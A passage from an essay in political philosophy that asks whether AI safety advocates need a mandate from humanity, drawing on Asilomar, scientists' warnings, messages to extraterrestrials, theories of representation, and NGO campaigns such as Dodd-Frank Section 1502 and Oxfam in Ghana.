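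The organisers had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Berg later explained that the programme was already full and that such uses of the technique were still speculative. Members of Science for the People, a radical scientists' group, had objected in an open letter that researchers should not judge the hazards of their own work. Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, praised the biologists for thinking about the consequences of their work. But he complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause, and that they had made public policy in private.

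The biologists argued in their defence that they had restricted only themselves. People do not usually need the public's permission to stop doing something dangerous, and Berg thought that the scientists had won trust because those with the most to gain from the research had been the first to raise the alarm. This is a good defence of the pause but a much weaker one of the decision to resume the research, because an accident could harm people who lived near the laboratory and had not been at Asilomar.

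Some of those people lived in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a laboratory for the more hazardous work. In the summer of 1976 Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings, and the city council asked for a halt to such experiments. The city then set up a review board of residents, none of them working in the field, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead with somewhat stricter safeguards than the national guidelines required, and the council wrote those safeguards into law. The board also insisted that such decisions should not be left to the scientific establishment.

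The residents reached nearly the same conclusion as the biologists, so their dispute was over who should decide, not over the biologists' judgement. The feared disasters never happened, and the National Institutes of Health began relaxing its rules in 1978. Asilomar has since become a model for scientists who want to govern their own field. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to the same conference centre to draw up principles for AI.

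### Two warnings to humanity

Environmental scientists have addressed humanity more openly than anyone else. In November 1992 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, published the *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*, written by its chairman, the physicist Henry Kendall. It begins, "Human beings and the natural world are on a collision course." More than 1,500 members of scientific academies in 69 countries had signed by the launch, and the total later reached about 1,700, including most of the living Nobel laureates in the sciences.

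William Ripple of Oregon State University and seven colleagues published a second notice in the journal *BioScience* in 2017. They found that nearly all the trends Kendall had listed had got worse, though the ozone layer was recovering. This time 15,364 scientists signed, about nine times as many as before. They came from 184 countries, close to every country on Earth, though a country counts if a single scientist there signed. The number of signatures grew partly because Ripple's group accepted any scientist, while Kendall had gone to members of academies.

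The signatories of the World Scientists' Warning to Humanity called themselves scientists and addressed humanity, so they claimed to speak to people, not for them. Their numbers supported that claim fairly well by making it hard to dismiss the alarm as the concern of a few Americans, but could not settle arguments about what to do. By the end of the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, about 425 scientists and other intellectuals had signed the Heidelberg Appeal, which attacked an "irrational ideology" opposed to scientific and industrial progress. The total later reached about 4,000, and some Nobel laureates signed both the appeal and the warning.

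Kendall's text showed some restraint about telling poor countries how to live. It named the developed nations as the world's largest polluters and told them to cut their overconsumption. Its five tasks included reducing poverty and stabilising population. Ripple and his colleagues went further and proposed that scientists estimate a sustainable size for the human population, which nations should then support as a goal. Ecologists can say how much land and water a given number of people would use, but they have no more standing than anyone else to decide how many people there should be or how well they should live, and nearly everyone has a stake in those decisions.

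### Messages sent for Earth

In all these cases, scientists who exceeded their authority had only said too much or, at worst, resumed their own experiments. In November 1974 the astronomer Frank Drake used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a three-minute message towards a star cluster some 25,000 light years away. The message contained a stick figure of a human, the number of people on Earth and the chemistry of DNA. Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal, protested that it was dangerous to reveal our existence to creatures who might be hostile.

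Drake's message was mostly a demonstration, because its target was so far away. Others have since sent messages to much nearer stars. In 2017 METI International, which the psychologist Douglas Vakoch founded to send such messages, helped to transmit one to a star about twelve light years away, so a reply could in principle arrive within decades. A group of scientists and others, including Elon Musk and the astronomer and novelist David Brin, had already issued a statement in 2015 calling for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent a message. They argued that signalling concerned everyone on Earth.

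The case for asking permission is stronger for radio messages to extraterrestrials than for anything else in this history. Nobody can recall a radio signal, and the worst outcome would affect everybody. Unlike Russell, the senders do more than recommend a course that governments are free to ignore, and unlike the biologists at Asilomar, they cannot say they have only restrained themselves. A message that includes a picture of a human would also seem to any recipient to come from all of humanity, whatever the senders intended.

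Vakoch and his allies reply that radio and television signals have been leaking into space for decades, and that any civilisation able to reach Earth could probably detect life here already. If so, a deliberate message adds little to the danger. They also doubt that the world would ever finish its discussion, in which case a rule requiring consensus would in effect be a permanent ban that, like the messages, nobody had voted for. The second point has some force, but waiting, unlike sending, keeps the choice open for people who have not yet been asked. No body yet has the authority to approve a message. The declaration of principles that searchers for extraterrestrial intelligence drew up in 1989 calls for international consultation before anyone answers a signal from space, but it is voluntary and does not cover messages sent before a signal has been received.

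## What a mandate from humanity would require

Even if the astronomers had wanted Earth's permission to send their messages, nobody could have given it. AI safety advocates are in much the same position, and critics who fault them for having no mandate should explain what one would look like. A mandate is permission to act or speak for others, so those others need a way to give it and a way to withdraw it.

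In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished two accounts of what makes someone a representative. In the first, people have authorised her to act for them, and in the second, she must later answer to them for what she has done. Pitkin thought neither was enough. Authorisation alone would let a representative ignore her voters once elected, and accountability alone would give her no guidance about what to do before they judged her. Elections provide both authorisation and accountability. As Gray and Warren (2024) explain in *What kind of power can citizens exercise beyond the state?*, people use their votes to choose a representative and, at the next election, to keep or remove her.

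A representative can act as a delegate, who does what her voters want, or as a trustee, who does what she thinks is good for them. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he owed them his judgement and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. An AI safety advocate who claimed to represent humanity would have to be a trustee on most questions, because few people have a settled view on superintelligence for a delegate to carry out. But Bristol's voters had elected Burke, and he gave up the seat in 1780 after they turned against him. An advocate who makes herself humanity's trustee claims the same freedom to use her own judgement without having been elected and without voters who could remove her.

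### Who would have to be asked

The usual answer is the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Williams, in *Deterritorializing Democratic Legitimacy*, traces it to a maxim of Roman private law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". Medieval lawyers applied the maxim to taxation and to representation in councils, and the American revolutionaries' slogan "no taxation without representation" belongs to the same tradition.

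The philosopher Robert Goodin argues that the principle leads to a world electorate. Whom a decision affects depends on how people vote, so nobody could list the eligible voters until after the vote. To avoid this, *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) includes everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision arising from any possible agenda. That is nearly everybody on Earth for nearly every decision. Goodin adds that including people with no stake does no harm if everyone votes purely on their interests, because those people would vote at random and their votes would cancel out.

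*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but objects that this reading makes the principle useless for its original purpose, drawing the boundaries of an electorate. The objection matters less here because human extinction would affect everyone on any reading, so the narrow and wide versions require asking the same people.

Both also leave out people who do not exist yet. Goodin points out that future generations have interests at stake but cannot vote, and he considers appointing guardians for them, as we do for young heirs. A guardian must know the person's interests and be willing to act on them even when they conflict with her own. Safety advocates might seem well suited to this role, since it is fairly easy to know that future people have an interest in there being a future at all. They would have a weaker claim to decide how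 much people alive now should give up for it. Someone also appoints a guardian and can replace her if she does the job badly.

The main alternative is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people who are subject to a rule. Williams distinguishes a narrower version, in which anyone under a coercive rule may contest it, from a wider one, in which they must share in making it. Either version is easier for the advocates to satisfy, because an open letter doesn't subject anyone to a rule. A treaty banning superintelligence would subject people to one, so its makers would have a duty to ask them.

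But even the all-subjected principle tends to expand the electorate. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin notes that states already claim the right to prosecute foreigners who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorism abroad, so many foreigners should have a vote on those laws. To work, a ban on superintelligence would have to bind people everywhere, so the electorate would again be worldwide. In *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024), Goodin and Arrhenius conclude that the all-subjected principle is best treated as part of the all-affected one.

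Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, doubts that either principle can settle who decides. She borrows Robert Nozick's example of a rejected suitor, who may be deeply affected by a woman's choice of husband but has no right to a vote on it. Candidates for a university post have more at stake than anyone on the hiring committee, yet nobody thinks they should sit on it. In her view, people affected by a decision more often have a claim to have their interests considered than a claim to a vote. Advocates could meet that demand without a world vote, by thinking carefully about how their proposals would affect people elsewhere. Critics can fairly ask how advocates would know this without consulting those people, but consultation, unlike worldwide consent, is possible at present.

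### Why there is no electorate of humanity

Votes have power only where there are organised ways of choosing and removing representatives and carrying out their decisions. Gray and Warren find these mostly missing at the global level. Citizens can press their own governments to act abroad, but their influence weakens as governments delegate to international bodies, whose officials are several steps away from any voter. Even the European Union, which Gray and Warren regard as one of the most impressive attempts to do better, drew complaints from Brexit campaigners that voters had lost control.

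Williams thinks the problem is deeper because, on issues such as climate change, no global institution has enough power to make binding decisions, so the world's people have nothing to control. Theorists have usually explained how a people comes to hold such power through the idea of popular sovereignty, which assumes a state with a territory. Goodin's single global democracy would require states to give up much of their power, and he accepts that striving for it might even be wrong in the world as it is, given how little people care about distant strangers.

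Nobody can obtain a strict mandate from humanity, including AI companies, the United Nations and the advocates' critics, although some governments do have mandates from their own citizens. If ranking the world's dangers required such a mandate, nobody could rank extinction as a low priority either. Letting AI companies continue also affects everybody, and humanity has not voted for that.

### How people can authorise someone they did not elect

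Some unelected speakers may be more accountable than others. After protesters disrupted the world trade talks in Seattle in 1999, *The Economist* asked "Who elected Oxfam?", meaning that nobody had. In *Who Elected Oxfam?*, Laura Montanaro uses the term "self-appointed representatives" for people and organisations that claim to represent others without election or public office, and argues that some of them can be democratic.

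Montanaro's doctoral thesis, *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives*, bases its case on the all-affected principle, which holds that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. Elections give a voice to the people inside a district, but decisions made there can harm people outside it. When the leaders of rich countries decide whether to cancel a poor country's debt, its people have no vote on those leaders. Someone who takes up their cause can make decision-makers notice them. Bono, one of Montanaro's main examples, admitted that the Africans he claims to represent "haven't asked me to represent them".

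People can approve a claim to speak for them after it has been made. According to Montanaro (2008), in *Self-Authorized Representatives*, they can do this by joining an organisation, donating to it, endorsing it publicly or voting in its internal elections. They can also hold it to account by leaving, damaging its reputation or complaining, which she calls "voice". She considers voice especially important because the poor rarely pay membership fees and cannot leave an organisation they never joined.

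The people who can authorise and sanction an organisation may not be the people it speaks for. Montanaro therefore separates the constituency that authorises a representative from the constituency affected by what the representative does. When they are different people, the representative may come to feel more responsible to the members and donors who keep it going. A British charity's supporters can cancel their donations over a dull campaign, but a farmer in Mali harmed by its trade policy can do very little to it. On her account, representation is democratic when the affected can themselves authorise and sanction the representative.

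Anyone can volunteer for an AI safety campaign group such as PauseAI, and leave if they dislike its direction. Signing an open letter is a weaker form of authorisation, since the signatory approves one text and has no say in what the organisers do next. Signing is also rare. Even by the highest count, the superintelligence statement has about one signature for every 60,000 people alive.

But these signatories have more at stake than Oxfam's donors. An Oxfam donor in Britain will not go hungry if the charity gets its policy wrong, whereas a PauseAI volunteer would die in the catastrophe she is trying to prevent. Because everyone who authorises an AI safety group faces the same danger as the people outside it, the group has no obvious reason to neglect those people when dealing with that danger.

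The remedy would affect the two constituencies differently. A long pause in AI development would delay any benefits of the technology, and someone whose illness a future system might help to cure would lose more from the delay than a healthy campaigner in California. People who think another problem is more urgent would see it get less attention. Most of these people have never heard of the advocacy groups and can influence them only by complaining, which works only if somebody in the organisation listens.

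Montanaro would probably class most AI safety groups as trustees. For her, a trustee responds to a group's needs but decides what those needs are without the group's input. She thinks trustees may still achieve something important and may be better than no representation at all. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who designs citizens' assemblies, is more critical. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she uses the example of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which a race to superintelligence carries a real chance of catastrophe. She complains that it presents the public as a population for elites to protect and leaves out what ordinary people want from AI.

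### What a self-appointed representative owes

Good conduct might replace some of what elections do for voters. Salkin (2022), in *Democracy within, justice without*, accepts that the usual complaints against informal representatives, such as that they are unauthorised and unaccountable, are strong reasons to think they act wrongly. But she argues that informal representation is permissible if representatives aim to fulfil two sets of duties, which can conflict. Duties of "democracy within" concern how representatives treat and relate to the people they represent, while duties of "justice without" concern how well their actions advance the aims of representing them.

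Salkin was writing about oppressed and marginalised groups, for whom an informal representative may be the only way to be heard. Humanity as a whole is not such a group, so a campaign has less excuse for claiming to speak for it uninvited. Still, the duties she assigns to informal representatives are a reasonable test for the Pro-Human AI Coalition, whose slogan presents it as representing humanity.

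The coalition does fairly well on "justice without". Safer systems and more control over personal data would benefit most people, and a broad alliance is more likely to achieve them than scattered campaigners. It does less well on "democracy within", because its member organisations can speak for themselves inside the coalition but the other people it claims to represent cannot. Its work on campaign messages is meant to change public opinion rather than find out what it is.

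The two sets of duties would soon conflict. If lawmakers offered the coalition a ban on superintelligence in return for dropping its demands about personal data, it might have a week to reply. Accepting could be the best thing for humanity, but there would be no time to find out whether people cared more about the data. A trade union in that position can ballot its members, but the coalition could only consult its member organisations and guess what everyone else wanted. It could avoid this problem by making the less striking claim that it speaks only for those organisations.

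### Assemblies and consultations run with AI

Advocates who wanted something closer to a mandate could support ways of asking the public, such as citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people chosen by lottery hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly recommended legalising abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world discussed the climate crisis and sent a declaration to the United Nations conference in Glasgow, but the declaration could not be put to a global referendum. Like Greenpeace, the assembly was unelected, but its members were not chosen for their opinions, which is the main reason to trust such a body.

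Landemore wants a global assembly on AI but fears it would take too long, so she proposes three stages. First, AI systems would question hundreds of millions of people, perhaps through AI companies' chatbots, and within months draft a statement of what people want AI to do and never to do. People from many countries would then debate the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could amend or replace the text. The result would not be legally binding, but she hopes it would gain moral weight over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has.

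Her evidence that this could work comes from trials by AI companies:

- In 2022 Meta ran online discussions in small groups about harassment in virtual reality, with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries.
- Meta held two more forums in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 people from several countries, on subjects such as whether chatbots should be open about what they are and how long companies should keep data.
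- In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, collected principles for a chatbot's behaviour from about 1,000 Americans. A model trained on them gave less biased answers in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles.
- In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries, within a single week, how they used AI and what they hoped for from it.

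In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to develop methods for collecting public views. Landemore, who advised the programme and so has some stake in the idea, says the programme fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

The trials show that companies can quickly question people in many countries, and that the answers can change how a model behaves. They are much weaker evidence that a company would let the public overrule it. A small team inside Anthropic, working with some outside experts, wrote the new principles that the company published for its model in January 2026. As Landemore describes them, none of these exercises asked whether companies should build superintelligence at all, or how the risk of extinction ranks against other problems, so they don't give safety advocates even a partial mandate.

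The most obvious objection is that the answers would be unrepresentative. Anthropic's 81,000 interviewees all already used its product, and a consultation through chatbots would miss everybody who cannot or will not use one. The software might also distort people's answers. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 AI models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The models often gave more extreme answers than the average respondent, and in some cases their answers were more secular or more individualist than those of any society. She suggests having several models check each other and reporting regions separately, so that disagreement between, for example, Western and African respondents stays visible.

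Landemore concedes that such a text would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion and kept the constitutions. This is a fair defence of a draft that people can revise, but a poor defence of using that draft to permit something irreversible, as superintelligence might be. AI companies also have a conflict of interest when they run a consultation on whether to restrain them, since whoever words the questions can influence the answers. Public bodies would have to run it, and Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly.

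Safety advocates have a particular reason to support this work, because an assembly could test for the public buy-in that the superintelligence statement calls for. It could do so more thoroughly than an opinion survey, since its members would have heard the arguments before answering. But an assembly might also conclude that unemployment matters more than extinction, or that the benefits of superintelligence justify the risk. Advocates seeking a mandate would have to be willing to accept those verdicts too.

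### Whether the advocates are unauthorised and unanswerable

The third step of the critics' argument is that AI safety advocates are neither authorised nor answerable. Humanity has certainly not authorised them, and their signatories and members could authorise them only on their own behalf.

The claim that advocates are unanswerable is partly wrong. Members can leave, signatories can publicly object, and scientists who exaggerate can lose the respect of their colleagues. Campaigners depend heavily on their reputations because they have little else to persuade with. But most of the people who would bear the burdens of the advocates' remedies cannot use any of these sanctions. The third step is therefore true if "answerable" means answerable to everyone affected.

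AI safety advocates have no mandate from humanity, but nearly everyone else with a view about what the world should do first also lacks one. The lack of a mandate is a good reason for the Pro-Human AI Coalition to change its slogan. Whether it is also a reason for anyone to stop warning about AI depends on the critics' first premise, that people who set the world's priorities need the world's permission or must answer to it. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein, for one, denies that representation is the right standard for judging aid charities.

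## Whether warning of a danger needs a mandate

To the demand for a mandate, advocates can reply that what they have mostly done is give a warning, and that nobody needs permission for that. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone may report evidence of a danger.
2. Other people should judge the report by the evidence for it, whether or not anybody elected the reporter.
3. So a warning needs no mandate.

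A mandate could matter to someone warning of a danger in two ways. It could give her the right to speak, or it could make her report more believable. The argument's first premise is that she already has that right, and its second is that a mandate would not make her report more believable. If both premises are true, she needs no mandate to warn. But the argument covers only warnings, and much of what advocates say goes further.

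### From a smell of smoke to an asteroid

Suppose a stranger walking past a block of flats at two in the morning smells smoke and rings every bell. The residents would ask her where the smoke was, not who appointed her, and they could check by opening their doors. If she was mistaken, they would lose some sleep, but she would have done wrong only if she had rung the bells without smelling anything.

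Suppose an astronomer calculates that an asteroid has a one in ten chance of hitting the Earth in fifteen years. Hardly anyone can check her calculation, and a false alarm would do more harm than a lost night's sleep, because people would sell their homes along the predicted path and governments would spend money on shelters. She should therefore take more care than the stranger. She should publish her observations so that other observatories can repeat the calculation, say how uncertain she is, and announce any correction as prominently as the original figure. But these are duties to be accurate, and winning an election would not help her fulfil them. If she had to wait for the world's permission to speak, everyone would lose years in which they could have acted.

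The same astronomer then insists on one way of deflecting the asteroid. She wants a spacecraft to push it gently for several years, moving the predicted point of impact eastwards until the asteroid misses the Earth. If the spacecraft breaks down halfway, the asteroid will land on a country that was not in danger before. Pushing it westwards would endanger different countries, and a third method would endanger nobody new but cost ten times as much. The astronomer can estimate these risks better than almost anyone, but her calculations don't determine who should bear them or how much everyone else should pay to spare those people.

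Someone who thinks that knowing the most about an asteroid entitles her to decide what to do about it commits what the philosopher David Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund argues that expertise does not confer authority, even if some people do know better than others what should be done. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" In a debate published by Cato Unbound (2006), he used the point to argue against giving economists or university graduates extra votes, on the ground that some reasonable citizens could doubt that their judgement was superior.

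The astronomer can recommend the eastward push without committing the fallacy, as any citizen may, and governments may ignore her. She claims the right to decide when she treats her knowledge of the orbit as a reason not to ask the countries under the path. She may also decide in effect, perhaps without meaning to, if governments rely on her so heavily that her recommendation is carried out before anyone else can contest it. And if she says "we must push it east" in the same tone she used to announce the orbit, her listeners may mistake a judgement about who should bear a risk for a scientific finding.

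When Hinton or Bengio reports that engineers cannot reliably check what goals an AI system has acquired, he is like an astronomer announcing an asteroid's orbit. His warning is harder to confirm, because observatories that repeat a calculation should get the same answer, while computer scientists with the same evidence disagree about extinction. The call to make preventing extinction a "global priority" goes further, because a ranking also depends on values. Nearly everyone would accept that ranking for an asteroid that was certain to hit, but when the probability is disputed and possibly small, the ranking depends more on people's values.

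A ban on superintelligence resembles the choice of which way to push, because the costs of delay would fall on some people more than others. The 2025 superintelligence statement only recommended a ban, so its signatories did not claim to decide the matter. However, it made strong public buy-in a condition for lifting the ban but not for imposing it. An advocate who thought the people affected should have a say in both decisions could ask for public buy-in before either one.

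### Why it still matters who gives the warning

Critics can object that choosing which danger to announce sets a priority. Suppose the astronomer also knows that lead from the observatory's old pipes is poisoning the village below, and she leaves it out of her press conference because the asteroid seems more important. Everything she says may be true and well supported, but she has still decided what the reporters will write about. Domino and Weedon's complaint that people choose which AI risks to name and measure is an objection of this kind.

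A warning is less neutral than AI safety advocates sometimes suggest, because they choose which danger to warn about. But a researcher who studies biased facial recognition rather than extinction makes the same kind of choice, so this is no reason to demand a mandate from the advocates alone. The choice matters more when few other people can get a hearing. An advocate's silence about other dangers does little harm if people who know about those dangers can reach the same newspapers, but a lot of harm if the newspapers only ever call the advocate.

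A second objection is that most people cannot judge a report by its evidence, so they have to judge the person who makes it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson accepts this in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012). She argues that policies based on complicated science can still be democratically legitimate, provided citizens can reliably tell which experts are trustworthy and what those experts agree on. The second premise therefore needs rewording to include the reporter's credibility. But experts do not become credible by being elected, so the conclusion still holds.

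The hundreds of signatures on the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement helped readers who know nothing about computing to make this kind of judgement. They are much weaker evidence of a consensus, because a list of signatories does not show how many of their colleagues would have refused to sign.

Trusting someone's advice requires more than trusting her report. To believe that the asteroid is coming, a listener needs to think the astronomer is competent and honest. To support the eastward push, he must also believe that she has given enough weight to what he cares about. If he lives under the eastern path and everyone who drew up the plan lives in the west, he has some reason to doubt that she has.

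### Judging advocates by their use of power

People who ask "Who elected Oxfam?" assume that Oxfam is a kind of representative. In *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014), Jennifer Rubenstein argues that this is a poor starting point for judging international charities that campaign on behalf of the poor. Most of them deny representing anyone, and theorists have no agreed test for whether they do:

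- If an organisation represents people only when it claims to, it can escape criticism by denying it.
- If it represents people whenever an audience thinks so, it has no say over the standard by which others judge it.
- If it represents people whenever it makes claims about what they want or need, many of its activities will fit that description and several others equally well.

Charities also do much besides representing people, such as passing information to local groups, pressing governments to keep their election promises and changing what a public debate is about. When they do represent people, they often don't do it well. The people affected cannot punish them for mistakes, their staff may not understand local politics, and their senior managers are mostly white people from rich countries. Such a charity should often step back and support someone better placed to speak, but the ideal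 of the good representative encourages it to represent people as well as it can.

Rubenstein also objects to the charities calling themselves "partners", because the word hides the inequality between an organisation that has money and one that needs it. She proposes judging them by how they use "quasi-governmental power", meaning the power to shape what coercive institutions do, directly or through public opinion. She thinks their chief duty is to avoid misusing that power or gathering too much of it.

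Some philosophers thought even this kind of scrutiny unnecessary. Rubenstein presented an earlier draft at Washington University in St. Louis, and political theorists there wrote up the discussion in *Jennifer Rubenstein* (2009). Kit Wellman argued that Oxfam, like *The Economist*, did not need to meet standards of representation, because policymakers listened to Oxfam for the strength of its claims. Julia Driver suggested that moral concerns carry their own authority. Rubenstein answered that an organisation may be wrong about what is a moral concern, or about how to deal with it. She thought it always regrettable, even when unavoidable, for someone to make decisions about other people's fundamental interests without being accountable to them. Many AI safety advocates would be drawn to Driver's position, but Rubenstein's answer applies to them too, since an advocate can be right that extinction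 matters enormously and still be wrong about how to prevent it.

### Congo's minerals and Ghana's health insurance

Rubenstein develops her standard from two campaigns. The first led to Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, an American law of July 2010. The section requires companies that use tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold to investigate and report where the minerals came from, because armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo profit from mining them. The American group ENOUGH and the British group Global Witness led the campaign. According to Rubenstein, they also helped to write the text and to choose the speakers at a public meeting on how to apply it, though ENOUGH denies involvement in the meeting. Many Congolese and American academics and activists had predicted that companies would take their business elsewhere and leave miners destitute. They also thought that minerals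 were only a minor cause of the war.

Later research mostly supports the critics of Section 1502. *More Legislation, More Violence?*, by Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, concludes that the law led to a de facto ban on small-scale mining of tin, tantalum and tungsten, which took away the livelihoods of hundreds of thousands of miners. The working paper *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights* links the law to more infant deaths in villages near the regulated mines. In *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found no evidence that the reporting rule had reduced violence. The rule had made companies better at tracing minerals, but violence had spread around small gold mines, perhaps because gold is easier to carry and harder to trace.

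Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence*, reached much the same result with data up to 2022. They are federal employees who thank the official in charge of the GAO report, so this is probably not independent confirmation. They also count a six-month mining ban by Congo's president as a reaction to the law. If he would have imposed it anyway, the campaigners deserve less of the blame.

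The second campaign was about health care in Ghana. In March 2011 Oxfam and three Ghanaian organisations published *Achieving a Shared Goal*, which put the share of Ghanaians covered by the national health insurance scheme as low as 18 percent, while the official figure implied 62 percent. The organisations wanted the government to replace the scheme with free care paid for by taxes. In *NHIA Position On OXFAM/ISODEC Report*, Sylvester Mensah (2011), the head of the insurance authority, called the figures "grossly inaccurate" and described the organisations as a group led by Oxfam attacking a home-grown scheme.

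Oxfam (2011) replied that the Ghanaian organisations had produced the report with its support, and that the authority was counting every insurance card it had ever issued, including expired ones. It also apologised for misquoting one figure. The authority later changed its method and published a much lower estimate. Ghana kept the scheme. When the government began to introduce free primary care in April 2026, President Mahama stressed that it would complement the insurance, not replace it (NHIS, *Prez Mahama launches Free Primary Healthcare Policy*, 2026).

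### Four ways to misuse influence over AI policy

Rubenstein identifies four misuses of power and pairs each with a principle. She suspects that some of her arguments apply to other kinds of organisation. AI safety groups exercise quasi-governmental power, as she defines it, whenever they help to shape laws.

The most serious misuse is to significantly undermine the basic interests of poor and marginalised people. Rubenstein argues that campaigners should not do this to any such person, and that the expected benefits of their policies to poor and marginalised groups should outweigh the harms. Section 1502 seems to have failed both tests, although she warned in 2014 that new evidence might change that judgement. An AI safety group might do the same if it won strict international controls on powerful chips that left hospitals in poor countries without software they depend on.

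Weighing benefits against harms restrains AI safety advocates very little, because anyone who gives extinction even a modest probability will find that preventing it outweighs almost any harm a policy does. The other half of the principle, which protects each person's basic interests, therefore matters more for them. Applied rigidly, it might forbid a measure that harmed a person's basic interests but saved her life, so it seems reasonable to count survival among those interests. Advocates would still need to look for a version of the controls that spared the hospitals.

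Even if Section 1502 had worked, ENOUGH and Global Witness would have misused their power by crowding out people with a better claim to speak for Congolese miners. Congolese organisations had foreseen many of the law's problems, and they lost a chance to gain experience and contacts. It also matters in itself that people take part in decisions about their own lives. Campaigners may displace others without intending to. The Ghanaian authority and the World Bank kept referring to "the Oxfam report", which annoyed the Ghanaians who had worked on it. Rubenstein concludes that campaigners should displace vulnerable groups and their more legitimate representatives as little as possible.

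An AI safety group would fail this test if it helped a parliamentary committee draw up a witness list of the group's own allies. It could not defend itself by saying that it never claimed to represent anyone, because the complaint is that it kept others out. Nobody has a better claim to represent humanity as a whole, but a trade union can speak for its members and a government for its citizens.

An advocacy group can step back without withdrawing entirely. In *NGOs as Agents of Global Justice*, Macdonald and Macdonald describe Ghanaian organisations that held public forums on the terms of an International Monetary Fund loan. International groups helped them get meetings with senior officials, and the final programme included several of the Ghanaian organisations' requests. An AI safety group with good access to ministers could likewise help other groups meet them.

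Suppose ENOUGH and Global Witness had been too busy to accept an invitation from congressional staff to write Section 1502. They would have harmed and displaced nobody, but they would have kept the power to interfere in Congolese lives without any pressure to consider Congolese interests and preferences. That power gives less powerful groups a reason to stay on good terms with them. The Congolese civil society leader Eric Kajemba said that his colleagues were "not very happy" with the two groups but were ready to work with them because they were so influential. Rubenstein's principle is that campaigners, and everyone else, should keep this power as small as possible.

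Oxfam had little power in Ghana, where officials, journalists and other organisations could argue back. An AI safety group would have a great deal of power if a ministry adopted its drafts without consulting anyone else, and small organisations hoping for an introduction to the ministry might then soften their criticism of the group. The group could reduce this power by publishing its drafts and asking the ministry to hold an open consultation. If a few powerful governments negotiated a treaty on AI, people in most other countries would have roughly as little say as Congolese miners had when the US Congress debated Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which covers conflict minerals.

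A richer organisation lowballs a poorer one when it makes an offer that leaves the poorer one better off, but that the poorer one accepts only because injustice has left it with nothing better. Rubenstein compares this to charging $100 for a $15 shovel after a snowstorm. She raises the possibility that Oxfam lowballed the Ghanaian organisations it worked with, but does not decide whether it did. An official at Oxfam in Ghana told her that the partners had handled the report equally.

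Suppose an AI safety foundation offers a Kenyan research group a grant to write about extinction, when the group would rather study the working conditions of content moderators. The group may be glad of the money, but its name on the report will make concern about extinction look more widely shared than it is. Rubenstein asks for wariness about such offers rather than a ban. A fairer offer would let the Kenyan researchers help choose the questions.

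### What remains of the first premise

The critics' first premise holds for people who make decisions for everyone but not for people who only warn. Advocates who recommend priorities or draft laws fall in between. They do not need a mandate from humanity, but the more influence they have, the more they owe the people their proposals would affect. These duties resemble the accountability in the premise, but they apply even if nobody can dismiss the advocate.

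Rubenstein draws her four principles from only two cases and offers them as guides. She accepts that campaigners may sometimes be justified in misusing their power to prevent a much worse abuse by someone else. An advocate who believes that everyone may die will be more tempted than most to invoke that exception. ENOUGH and Global Witness could have made the same defence, since they were trying to stop armed groups from terrorising civilians. But they helped to shut out of the debate the people who argued that the remedy would not work.

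## Whether a shared interest in survival gives authority

A campaigner who admits she has no mandate may still feel sure of her ground. Hardly anyone wants a machine to kill them, so she may think she can say so on everyone's behalf without waiting for a vote. Her argument runs:

1. Almost everyone has an interest in surviving.
2. AI safety advocates promote that interest.
3. Whoever promotes an interest that people share may speak for them on it.

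If it works, advocates may do more than warn people about extinction. They may represent them.

### An old defence of unelected representatives

Eighteenth-century British politicians used a similar argument to explain why Parliament could govern people who had no vote. Most British adults could not vote, and growing towns such as Manchester and Birmingham sent no members to the House of Commons. Defenders of this system said that members represented these people "virtually" because the two groups shared the same interests. Edmund Burke gave the best-known definition in *A Letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe on the Catholics of Ireland* (1792). He wrote that virtual representation exists where there is "a communion of interests, and a sympathy in feelings and desires" between the people and those who act in their name, although the people did not choose them.

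Burke thought virtual representation could be better than elected representation, since voters make mistakes. But he was writing about Irish Catholics, whom the law barred from voting, and he denied that they were virtually represented, because the Protestants in the Irish parliament felt too little sympathy for them. He also thought virtual representation could not last long without some real representation to support it, and he wanted some Catholics to have the vote.

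Hanna Pitkin traced Burke's confidence to his idea of an interest. He thought of interests as few, broad and objective, like the interest of farmers or of merchants, so a sensible member of Parliament could know them without asking anybody. Pitkin thought most political questions are different, because what is good for people depends partly on what they want. For her, a representative must act in people's interest and also respond to them, and she owes them an explanation if she keeps disagreeing with them. Survival looks like one of Burke's interests, because an advocate can know that people are better off alive without asking them.

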